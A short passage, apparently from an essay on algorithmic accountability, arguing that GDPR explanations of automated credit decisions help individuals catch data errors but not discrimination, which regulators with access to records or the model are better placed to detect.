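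The GDPR requires an explanation to be concise and intelligible. A judge decides whether the text meets that standard, and nobody has to test whether the recipient understood the explanation. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, people who had read an explanation often drew conclusions that it did not support. A company could still be complying with the law if its customers made the same mistake.

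How much an explanation helps also depends on the kind of challenge. If the bank has somebody else's debts on file, the woman can spot the mistake as soon as she sees her data. To show that the model discriminates, she would have to know how it treats people like her in other postcodes, which even a complete and accurate letter about her own application could leave out. An authority that can demand the bank's records, or run its model on many applications, is much better placed to find out.
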